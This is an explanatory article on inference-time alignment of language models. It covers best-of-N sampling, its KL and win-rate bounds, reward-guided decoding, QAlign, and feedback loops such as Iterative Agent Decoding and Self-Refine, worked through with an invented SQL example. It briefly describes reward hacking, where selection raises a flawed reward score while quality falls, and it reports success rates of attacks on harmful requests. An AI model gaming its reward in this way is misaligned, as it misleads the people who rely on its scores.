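# Reward scores and written critiques as feedback in inference-time alignment

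## What inference-time alignment is and how best-of-N works

Inference-time alignment brings a language model's output closer to what people want by using extra computation while the model answers, instead of retraining it. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by drawing one token after another. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged. It draws several responses and returns one, or it puts an assessment of an earlier response into the prompt and lets the model write again.

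"Alignment" has a broad meaning in this literature. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) list agreement with human preferences, acceptance by a proof checker, and passing a suite of software tests as possible goals. In this sense, a database query that returns the right rows is better aligned than one that doesn't.

Inference-time alignment is attractive largely because many developers lack the access needed to retrain a model. Many can use a model only through a commercial interface (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025, *On the Role of Feedback in Test-Time Scaling of Agentic AI Workflows*). Even with full access, retraining for every new kind of failure is often impractical (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*).

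### The base model and its evaluators

The base model is the language model that writes the responses. It is called "base" because the procedure starts from it and keeps its weights fixed, though it may already have had extensive training to follow instructions.

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and it usually learns to do so from human preferences. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people read pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one, and the reward model learned to predict the odds of their choice. The recipe has changed little since. The developers of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The usual training formula is the Bradley–Terry model,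 which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, y⁺, to the second, y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities. A reward score therefore ranks a response against others to the same prompt and does not measure how good it is in absolute terms, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses.

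The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward model for tasks with right and wrong answers. Outcome reward models estimate the probability that a solution ends in a correct answer, while process reward models score each step of the reasoning. Both are trained on correctness labels rather than preference pairs.

A verifier is anything that scores or checks a response, such as a reward model, a test suite or a comparison with a reference answer. A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a response. It can return a score, a written critique or both. A critique identifies what is wrong with the response and may propose a correction. A self-critique is the base model's critique of its own response.

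### Sampling, evaluation and feedback

Chakraborty and colleagues divide inference-time alignment into three parts. Sampling produces one or more responses, evaluation assigns them scores or critiques, and feedback uses the evaluation to change the input or the probabilities for the next decoding step. Many methods stop after evaluation, but those with a feedback loop include all three parts.

Lin and Zhang sort existing methods by the size of the decoding step. Token-level methods use a reward model to influence the choice of every next token. Segment-level methods generate a coherent stretch of text and refine it before moving on to the next. Response-level methods generate complete responses before evaluating anything. Whole responses are the main case, because ordinary reward models are trained on complete responses and users of closed models often cannot intervene in anything smaller.

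An invented example shows the difference between these procedures. A shop's database has one table of customers and one of orders, and a user asks for the names of all customers who placed no order in 2025. A test copy of the database contains three customers. Ana ordered in 2024 and 2025, Ben ordered only in 2024, and Chloe has never ordered. The correct result is Ben and Chloe.

Asked once, the base model writes this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

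`SELECT DISTINCT c.name FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year <> 2025`

The query runs without an error and returns Ana and Ben, but it finds customers who have at least one order from another year, which is not what the user asked for. If only one answer is generated, the user gets a wrong list that looks right.

Best-of-N draws N independent responses and returns the one the verifier scores highest. With N = 4, the base model might produce the following drafts.

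| Draft | Approach | Result on the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the tables and keeps orders from other years | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | Keeps customers without orders in the join, but applies the same filter | Ana, Ben |
| 3 | Selects customers for whom no order from 2025 exists | Ben, Chloe |
| 4 | Refers to a column that does not exist | Error |

Draft 2 is nearly right, but it leaves out Chloe because her order year is empty and SQL does not treat an empty value as different from 2025. A verifier that compares each result with the known list picks draft 3. A reward model would have to identify draft 3 from the text of the queries, which is harder because drafts 1 and 2 look plausible. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier because it draws several answers and returns the most frequent one. Here it returns the wrong list, Ana and Ben, because two drafts agree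 on it.

A feedback loop revises draft 1. A judge reads the request and the query and writes that the join drops customers who have never ordered, while the filter lets through anyone who also ordered in another year. The loop then puts the request, the draft and this critique in the base model's next prompt. The critique makes the model more likely to look for customers without a 2025 order and write something like draft 3, but doesn't guarantee it. If only scores are available, the loop can instead show the model two drafts and mark the one that passed more tests.

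The base model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). Best-of-N samples every draft from the same distribution, π(· | x). The loop of Chakraborty and colleagues samples draft t + 1 from π(· | x, ŷₜ, fₜ), where ŷₜ is the best response so far and fₜ is the feedback. Both methods use the same model weights, but the loop changes the model's input each round. A computer can generate the N drafts of best-of-N simultaneously because they are independent, whereas each round of the loop has to wait for the one before.

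### Best-of-N as a probability distribution

Best-of-N draws responses y₁, …, y_N independently from π(· | x), computes the scores r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_N), and returns the response with the highest score. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, credit Cobbe and colleagues with the canonical version for mathematics, in which a trained verifier ranks several solutions to the same problem. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that selection by a learned reward model has become standard practice where no direct check of correctness exists.

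Although the base model does not change, the combined procedure behaves like a new model with its own probabilities. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive them as follows. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two different responses share a score, best-of-N therefore returns y with probability

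π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

This formula limits how much best-of-N can raise the probability of a response y. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y, which happens with probability at most N · π(y | x). With sixteen samples, a given response is therefore at most sixteen times as likely as in a single draw, however high its reward score.

How far does the procedure move away from the base model overall? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π_N(y | x) / π(y | x)) over responses that best-of-N returns. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Researchers like to keep it small, on the view that a small divergence preserves the abilities the base model already has. For best-of-N,

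KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 0.64 nats at N = 4. The expression comes from thinking about ranks. If every single response is very unlikely, the rank of one draw among all possible responses can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, and the highest rank u among N draws has the density N·u^(N−1). The average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under this density is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Earlier papers treated the expression as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, assuming that all responses to a prompt have different scores and that the number of possible responses is finite. The bound is close to the true value when even the most likely response has a probability far below 1/N², so that the N draws almost never contain the same response twice. It can be far too high when the model has only a few likely responses. In their example, a model has two equally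 likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-4 then returns the good output 94% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats. As N increases, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. They found a milder gap when they asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, for the capital of France, where the bound was already loose at about 20 samples. The bound is probably looser for short SQL queries, where drafts often coincide, than for long essays.

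The win rate measures the improvement that comes with this divergence. It is the probability that a best-of-N response scores higher than a single fresh response from the base model, with ties counting half. The comparison involves N + 1 draws, N for best-of-N and one for its opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), or 80% at N = 4. This is also an upper bound, because ties lower the win rate. In the two-output example, best-of-4 reaches only 72%.

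The table below shows the two formulas alongside the probability that at least one of N drafts is good, for requests where a single draft has a 30% or 2% chance of being good.

| N | Bound on KL (nats) | Ideal win rate | A good draft among N, at 30% each | A good draft among N, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 76% | 8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 99.7% | 28% |
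| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | almost 100% | 73% |

The win rates in the table assume that the score used to select a response also decides which response wins, so they measure gains in the score and not necessarily in quality. For this reason, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a separate judge in their *InfAlign* experiments. If the reward model has systematic errors, the score can even rise while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

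### Coverage

The last two columns of the table concern coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. If a single response is good with probability p, all N independent responses fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.3, four responses include a good one 76% of the time. At p = 0.02, sixteen responses include a good one only 28% of the time, and reaching 76% takes 71 responses.

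These figures apply to one request. A benchmark contains many requests with different values of p, so the formula should be computed for each request and the results averaged, as *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out. Averaging p first can give a very different answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-2B, a small model from that year, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86% of them. The successes were evidently concentrated on a small part of the set, and for most of the remaining problems even 10,000 attempts were too few. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of the problems with the same number of attempts. In theory, any model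 that gives every text some probability will eventually write the solution, but the samples needed may cost too much.

Sampling alone produced large gains on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each, and 56% when Brown and colleagues allowed 250 attempts per fault and used each project's own tests to identify the successes. These conditions are favourable for best-of-N because the tests can verify which answers are correct.

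Without such a verifier, good drafts can go unselected. Brown and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best improvement from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap persists in newer models. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a screen. Choosing the best of eight attempts with knowledge of the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single standard answer, whereas choosing the attempt closest to all the others changed it by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. Correct clicks often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so a rule that favours agreement will miss them. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe recognising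 right answers, rather than generating them, as the bottleneck.

Best-of-N can fail because none of the samples is acceptable or because the reward model picks the wrong one, and the result often does not show which happened. Lin and Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests, with the start of a compliant reply already filled in. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with a single answer and still 34.3% of the time with the best of 64. They attribute this to coverage, meaning that search cannot recover acceptable replies when the base model rarely produces them. That is plausible, but the success rate alone does not rule out that some of the 64 replies were safe and the reward model scored an unsafe one higher.

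The two limits also interact. Huang and colleagues measure coverage against a better target model π*, using the average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over the responses of π*. If π* is the base model restricted to its good responses, this coefficient C equals 1/p, which is about 3 at p = 0.3 and 50 at p = 0.02. They prove that when C is at least 16, for any selection procedure there are cases in which the result falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. In these cases, poor coverage magnifies the reward model's errors, and drawing more samples does not remove the problem. The bound is a worst-case result and does not show how often such cases occur.

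### The case for feedback

Selection can only return drafts that the base model already samples. When p is 0.02, all sixteen drafts are wrong in 72% of cases, so even a perfect verifier has no correct draft to select. Feedback can change what the base model samples next. The factor-of-N limit on best-of-N does not apply to feedback, because the later drafts no longer come from π(· | x).

Raising p, the chance that a single draft is good, can help most when a set of drafts is least likely to contain a good one. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the rate at which the chance of finding a good draft among N samples rises with p as N(1 − p)^(N−1). With ten samples, this rate is 10 when p is close to zero and one hundred-millionth when p is 0.9. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.10 lifts the chance of finding a good draft among sixteen from 28% to 81%. Raising p by the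 same eight points from 0.6 would add almost nothing, because sixteen drafts would already almost always contain a good one.

In a loop, p can differ from round to round. If pₜ is the chance that draft t is good after all earlier ones have failed, a loop of N drafts finds a good one with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). In the SQL example, suppose the base model gets the query right 2% of the time unaided, but 30% of the time after reading a useful critique. One draft followed by three revisions then succeeds in 66% of cases, compared with 8% for four independent drafts. This advantage depends on the assumed 30%. If a critique merely repeats the request, p stays the same, and the loop takes longer without improving the chance of success. A misleading critique can lower p. If the unaided model succeeds 30% of the time and bad advice reduces this to 10%, the loop finds a correct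 query in 49% of cases, compared with 76% for four independent drafts.

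## Feeding reward scores back between decoding steps

A written critique can describe a specific error, such as an SQL query missing customers who have never ordered, but a score of 0.4 doesn't identify the error. A program outside the model can still use the score to change the next decoding step by adjusting token probabilities, selecting a segment of text, or choosing which draft to continue from. Alternatively, the program can put earlier drafts in the prompt with their scores or ranking and let the base model infer what to change.

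### Adjusting token probabilities

The smallest decoding step is a single token. Let y be the text so far and v a possible next token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for steering the choice of v with a reward:

π′(v | x, y) ∝ π(v | x, y) · exp(w · r(x, y + v))

The program multiplies each token's base probability by the exponential of w times its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The weight w sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and w = 0 leaves them unchanged.

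Suppose the base model has written `SELECT c.name FROM customers c` and has three plausible ways to continue. The rewards are invented.

| Next token | Base probability | Reward | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `JOIN` | 60% | 0 | 36% | 14% |
| `LEFT` | 25% | 0.5 | 24% | 16% |
| `WHERE` | 15% | 1.5 | 40% | 70% |

The reward makes `WHERE` the most likely continuation, and a `WHERE` clause is a good place to test for missing 2025 orders. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, only the differences between the rewards matter.

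*ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies this rule to the k most likely tokens at each step, then either takes the token with the highest combined score or samples from the adjusted probabilities. The reward model has to evaluate k continuations for every token written, so a 128-token response at k = 10 requires 1,280 evaluations. Reusing earlier computations means each evaluation takes fairly little compute.

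The method was tested on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the same reward model steered the text and scored the result. GPT-4, as a separate judge, preferred the steered response or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons.

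As Khanov and colleagues increased w, the weight given to the reward at each token, the average reward rose, peaked and then fell. They suspect that a high weight favours immediate reward at the expense of the rest of the response. Ordinary reward models are trained on complete responses, but token-level guidance uses them to score unfinished ones. For example, a query that stops at `WHERE` is not yet right or wrong, and its value depends on how the base model is likely to finish it.

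In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) replace the reward with a value function, V(x, y), which is the average final reward when the base model completes the partial response y to the prompt x by itself. If a correct SQL query earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model finishes correctly 40% of the time after `WHERE` but 5% after `JOIN`, the values are 0.40 and 0.05. They prove that using V in place of the reward gives the best available trade-off at each token between the expected final reward and the KL divergence from the base model.

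V cannot be computed exactly for long texts, so a separate model, the prefix scorer, estimates it. One way to train the scorer is to have the base model write complete responses and teach the scorer to predict the final reward from every partial version. Another is to make the scorer's value for a partial response match the average of its values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The second method can use responses written by other models or people. Both methods leave the base model's weights unchanged but require training the scorer in advance.

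*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model that is a language model and gives every possible next token a probability. The program raises this probability to a power λ and multiplies it by the base model's. This lets a developer who can afford to train a reward model with one or seven billion parameters steer a base model with 70 billion. One pass through the reward model covers all candidate tokens, whereas ARGS needs k separate evaluations.

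All these methods need the base model's next-token probabilities, at least for the leading candidates, and control over which token comes next. Many users of closed models have neither.

### Choosing between segments

Larger decoding steps require less access to the base model. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer evaluates them, and the program keeps the best one. The base model then continues from the extended text. The program doesn't need token probabilities, but the base model has to accept a partial response and continue it.

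If the block length M covers the whole response, this is best-of-N with N = K. Shorter blocks apply the selection repeatedly, so a good opening is kept even if the first continuation after it is poor. Using a small PaLM 2 model as the base, Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. Text also begins to appear after the first block, whereas best-of-N must finish every response before returning one.

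*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain in worst-case reward across several objectives on 1,024 HH prompts. Choosing among four 16-token blocks at each step gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among sixteen complete 256-token responses. It also required about a quarter of the generated text, since each position gets four attempts instead of sixteen.

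The saving may come with a larger departure from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of blockwise selection by applying the best-of-N bound to each block and adding the results. A response of 256 tokens contains sixteen blocks of 16, so choosing among four candidates for each block gives a bound of 16 × 0.64, or about 10.2 nats. For best-of-16, the bound is 1.84 nats. In their experiments, Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10 nats, because beyond that point models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a comparison at equal K can understate how far blockwise selection departs from the base model.

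Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, suggest sampling more candidates for the early blocks of a response than for later ones, because the opening often determines the rest. A budget of twelve candidates over four blocks could be split as 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. They compared this decaying schedule with best-of-30 at the same budget, using eight models and four datasets on harmlessness, film-review sentiment and school mathematics. The decaying schedule had the higher win rate against the unaided model in 31 of 32 comparisons, all except Pythia-6.9B on mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, for example, it won 78.0% of the time and best-of-30 won 68.7%.

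An even schedule did worse than the decaying one, and a schedule that saved most candidates for the end did worst. This makes sense for harmful requests, since the first sentence usually determines whether the model refuses. Quamar and colleagues expect other tasks to need different schedules. They give the example of a program's final return statement, where late tokens may matter more.

Blockwise selection can't undo an earlier choice. If the SQL query already contains an ordinary `JOIN`, which drops customers without orders, better choices later in the query will rarely return Chloe to the results. Quamar and colleagues also tested a version that keeps several partial responses at once, which reduces this risk but uses part of the budget on partial responses that the program later discards.

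### Accepting or rejecting a partly rewritten draft

QAlign starts from a complete draft and can return to any point in it. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, build the method on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of procedures that draw samples from a difficult distribution by making a long series of small random changes. The distribution they want is

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

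This has the same form as the token-level rule, but applies to whole responses. A small β gives the reward more influence.

The base model first writes a draft y. The program then picks a position in the draft at random, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. This produces a second draft, y′. The program accepts y′ with probability

min{1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β) · |y|/|y′|}

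where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If it accepts, the next rewrite starts from y′. Otherwise it starts from y again.

If β is 0.5 and the new draft scores half a point lower than the old one, the program accepts it with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, when both drafts are the same length. If the old draft has 100 tokens and the new one 80, the length ratio raises the probability to 46%. The ratio corrects for the random choice of position, since any particular position is less likely to be chosen in a longer draft. The program always accepts a draft of equal length with a higher score.

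QAlign deliberately accepts some worse drafts. If it accepted only better ones, it could get stuck on a draft whose small variations are all worse, and it would search for the highest score instead of sampling from π*. It also needs no token probabilities, because the base model's probabilities for the old and new endings appear in both the target distribution and the chance of proposing the change, and they cancel. Faria and Smith point out that QAlign could therefore run through a commercial interface that lets users supply the beginning of a response, though they tested only open models.

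The score determines which draft the base model partly rewrites in the next step. It doesn't show where the fault lies, so the program chooses where the rewrite starts without that information. In the query `SELECT DISTINCT c.name FROM customers c JOIN orders o …`, starting just before `JOIN` allows the base model to take a different approach, while starting near the end leaves the join in place and probably wastes the step. Successive drafts also share their openings, which, as Faria and Smith acknowledge, limits how quickly the chain explores new responses.

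QAlign chooses its final answer by majority vote over the drafts in the chain, rather than returning the highest-scoring draft. For open-ended tasks, it picks the draft that overlaps most with the others in wording. Faria and Smith tested QAlign on Tülu3-8B-SFT with 1,024 samples per question and a general-purpose reward model. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.1%, compared with 62.3% for majority voting over independent samples and 53.5% for best-of-N. Majority voting with a version of the model fine-tuned on 271,000 preference pairs reached 65.6%.

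Best-of-N scored below plain majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model, so the reward model was poor at picking the single best answer. Weighted majority voting isolates the effect of QAlign's sampling because it uses the same reward model and targets the same distribution, but draws its samples independently. It averaged 59.2%. Much of QAlign's lead over it comes from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, where QAlign scored 75.4% and weighted voting 49.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference was 3.3 points. The feedback appears to have helped, but by less than the overall averages suggest.

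In a separate test on school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a specially trained reward model, best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign over part of the range of compute budgets. With more computation, best-of-N's error rate began to rise, while QAlign's continued to fall.

### Following the reward gradient

A reward model is differentiable, so someone with access to its weights can compute the gradient of the score as well as the score itself. The gradient shows how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This is hard to apply to text because text consists of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between `JOIN` and `WHERE`.

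Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, work with logits instead of text. Logits are the raw numbers that a language model converts into token probabilities, and they can change by any small amount. The method, called SEA, starts from the logits of an ordinary response and repeats the following update for a fixed number of steps:

z ← z + η · ∇[ln π(z | x) + α · r(x, z)] + noise

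Here z is the logits of the whole response, η is the step size, and α is the reward weight. The first term in the brackets keeps the response likely under the base model, and the second raises the response's reward. The noise makes this a sampling procedure, whose target is again the base distribution tilted by the reward. After the last step, the program converts the logits into text.

Each update can change every position at once, so a harmful opening doesn't commit the model to a harmful continuation the way it tends to in left-to-right generation. Yuan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 77.51% over the next-best method on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. But their method relies on approximations. The models receive mixtures of tokens that differ from normal text, and the sampling usually runs for too few steps to converge.

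The results also show that a reward score can be a poor measure of the quality it is meant to represent. With a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, best-of-64 sampling had a higher average reward than ARGS (−7.16 versus −8.76), but more of its responses were harmful (43.85% versus 25.96%).

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* presents GGRO, a method that uses the reward gradient to choose "nudging" tokens and inserts them at a few positions. The base model generates the rest of the text normally. This is meant to make decoding more stable.

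### Putting earlier attempts in the prompt

The methods described so far differ in what they require of the base model.

| Method | What the score changes | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS, tokenwise controlled decoding | Probability of each next token | Next-token probabilities |
| Blockwise selection | Which segment stays in the response | Continuing a given opening |
| QAlign | Which draft to rewrite in part | Continuing a given opening |
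| SEA | The logits of the whole response | Weights and gradients |

A service that accepts a prompt and returns a finished response gives no access between decoding steps. The score can then be supplied only in the prompt, and its effect depends on how the base model interprets it.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced a simple version called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). The program writes a "meta-prompt" with a task description and a list of earlier solutions and their scores. The language model proposes new solutions, and the program scores them and adds them to the list with their scores for the next step.

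One of OPRO's main uses is to find a good prompt for a whole class of problems. Each "solution" is a prompt, and its score is the accuracy it achieves on training problems with known answers. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of the limitations of small models as optimisers, gives an example in which the model must find a good opening sentence for answers to mathematics problems. "The number asked for is" scores 39, no opening at all scores 40, "The answer is" scores 51, and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. A capable model might guess from these scores that openings which lead into working out a result do better than openings which announce it.

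A list like this is informative because it shows several attempts scored on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. A reward model's score usually has no such scale, so adding "reward: 0.4" to a single draft gives the base model almost no information about the draft's quality. Scoring two drafts at least shows which is better.

### Iterative Agent Decoding

Chakraborty and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD). They say that putting a bare score in the prompt wastes much of its information and often brings no meaningful improvement. IAD instead uses the scores to rank drafts, then shows the model the drafts themselves. Their results tables don't include a version of IAD that receives only the scores, so the experiments don't test this design choice.

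Let R(x, y) be the verifier's score, ŷₜ the best draft so far, and fₜ the feedback text. Each round proceeds as follows.

1. The base model writes a new draft, yₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, ŷₜ, fₜ).
2. The verifier scores the new draft, and the program compares it with the best so far. The higher-scoring of the two becomes bₜ₊₁ and the lower-scoring wₜ₊₁.
3. The winner becomes the new best draft, ŷₜ₊₁ = bₜ₊₁.
4. The program builds the next feedback text by joining three pieces, fₜ₊₁ = instruction ⊕ "Best:" bₜ₊₁ ⊕ "Worst:" wₜ₊₁.

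The instruction is the same for every task, roughly to improve on the best response while avoiding the mistakes of the worst. The program repeats the round until its budget runs out, then returns the best response.

In these equations, "worst" means the loser of the latest comparison, not the worst draft so far. If a new draft fails to beat the best one, it becomes the negative example in the next prompt. The prompt leaves out older drafts, so it doesn't keep growing as OPRO's does, but the base model may repeat mistakes from those drafts.

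The invented request from the first section shows two rounds of this. The user wants the names of all customers who placed no order in 2025. Three tests on the test copy check that Ana is absent, Ben is present and Chloe is present, and the score is the share of tests passed. The first draft is the familiar one:

`SELECT DISTINCT c.name FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year <> 2025`

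It returns Ana and Ben and scores 1/3. There is nothing to compare it with yet, so the prompt for the first round contains only this draft and the instruction to improve it. Suppose the base model then writes:

`SELECT DISTINCT c.name FROM customers c LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year <> 2025 OR o.year IS NULL`

This query keeps customers without orders. It returns all three names and scores 2/3, so it becomes the best draft and the first query becomes the worst. For the second round, the base model receives both queries with their labels. A successful revision would be:

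`SELECT c.name FROM customers c LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id AND o.year = 2025 WHERE o.customer_id IS NULL`

This looks for a 2025 order for each customer and keeps those who have none. It returns Ben and Chloe and passes all three tests.

The comparison in the second prompt explains only part of this success. The two queries differ in how they treat customers without orders, so the labels show that Chloe belongs on the list. Both queries wrongly include Ana, so the comparison doesn't reveal that error, and the base model has to find it by checking the better query against the request. The feedback also doesn't show that a test is still failing, because IAD includes the ranking but not the scores.

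The example also shows that the first revision can't benefit from comparing earlier drafts. Chakraborty and colleagues report an advantage over best-of-N on Sketch2Code with only two calls that generate a page. In this task, a model turns a rough drawing of a web page into HTML. If those runs followed the published equations, the second call had only one earlier page to work from, so the advantage would come from revising a draft rather than from contrasting a good draft with a bad one.

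In the paper's SQL experiments, the judge that predicted the score also wrote advice on how to improve the query, so the evidence for score-only feedback comes mainly from Sketch2Code.

They also prove that the best draft never moves further from the ideal, provided the verifier ranks responses in the same order as an ideal model would. The guarantee follows from always keeping the higher-scoring of two drafts. It would hold even if the prompt contained no feedback, and it also holds for best-of-N as N increases. It therefore gives no reason to expect faster progress from the loop.

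### The analogy with zeroth-order optimisation

Chakraborty and colleagues explain why best and worst drafts should help by comparing IAD with zeroth-order optimisation, which searches for a function's maximum by evaluating it at chosen points, without computing a gradient. For example, if a function has the value 4.0 at x = 1 and 4.4 at x = 1.2, its slope is about 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so the next point to try should be somewhat to the right of 1.2.

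Two evaluations are enough here because the exact difference between the points is known. The points lie on one line, so "further in the same direction" has a definite meaning. With many variables, the optimiser changes them along a direction it selects, so the change that produced the difference in value is still known.

Two drafts of a text can differ in many ways at once. One question in BIRD, the benchmark for the SQL experiments, asks which active school district has the highest average reading score. Chakraborty and colleagues print two queries for this question. The first takes the district's name from the table of schools and averages the schools' reading scores within each district. The second takes the name from the table of test scores, uses the highest score in each district instead of the average, and removes schools without a reading score. The removal hardly matters because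 SQL ignores empty values when it computes an average or a maximum.

If the verifier ranks one of these queries higher, the base model still has to infer why. The reason might be that the query used the maximum, took the name from the right table, or removed empty scores. A model that has enough knowledge of the database and the question can make a good guess, but then that knowledge determines how to improve the query, and the scores only confirm which draft is closer to correct. A model without that knowledge could just as easily copy an irrelevant feature of the better query.

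The analogy is also imperfect because a numerical optimiser can use the size of the difference between scores to decide how far to move, while IAD uses only their order. This makes the feedback less sensitive to small errors in the scores, but the prompt looks the same whether the better draft is almost perfect or only slightly less wrong than the other. The analogy works best for drafts that differ in one important respect, like the first two queries in the customer example.

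Long outputs make it harder for the model to infer why one scored higher than another. The HTML pages in Sketch2Code ran to more than 2,000 tokens, but Chakraborty and colleagues put only the first 200 to 300 tokens of the best and worst pages in the prompt. They were concerned that complete pages would keep the model too close to its earlier attempts and make its next outputs less varied. The base model therefore saw at most about 15% of each page, but the score depended on the layout of the whole page, so the difference that decided the ranking could easily lie in the part the model didn't see. HTML files usually begin with general settings and style rules, so the excerpts may have contained useful information about the layout but little of the page's content.

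*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) compares language models with gradient-based optimisers and contrasts two kinds of prompt. OPRO's prompt lists earlier attempts with their scores and tells the model to analyse them and write a better one. A prompt from another method, PE2, shows the model the examples that the current attempt got wrong, with the correct answers, and asks it to explain the errors. The paper calls this second prompt the one "for gradient", because the explanation gives a direction for improvement that the model would have to guess from a list of scores. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly expect that, for their HTML pages, a judge that marks which part of the code needs changing would give more targeted feedback than a pair of ranked excerpts.

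## Feeding written critiques back between decoding steps

Unlike a score, a written critique can include where the error is, what causes it and how to repair it. In the example of customers without a 2025 order, many faults could produce the first query's score of 1/3, but a useful critique would trace the error to the `JOIN` and the `WHERE` clause and propose a replacement for both.

More detailed critiques can also fail in more ways. A critic can flag a correct clause as wrong, or find the real error but recommend a fix that makes the query worse.

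### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model to write the response, the critique and the revision. The method needs a separate prompt for each task but no training.

1. The model writes a first response, y₀, to the request x.
2. It receives x and the latest response, yₜ, and writes a critique, cₜ.
3. If the critique contains a signal to stop, or the program has reached its limit of four rounds, the program returns yₜ.
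4. Otherwise the model receives x and every earlier response with its critique, and writes yₜ₊₁. The program goes back to step 2.

Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes, so the prompt grows with each round, while Iterative Agent Decoding keeps only two drafts. Self-Refine also normally returns the last response instead of the highest-scoring one, so a bad revision can replace a good draft.

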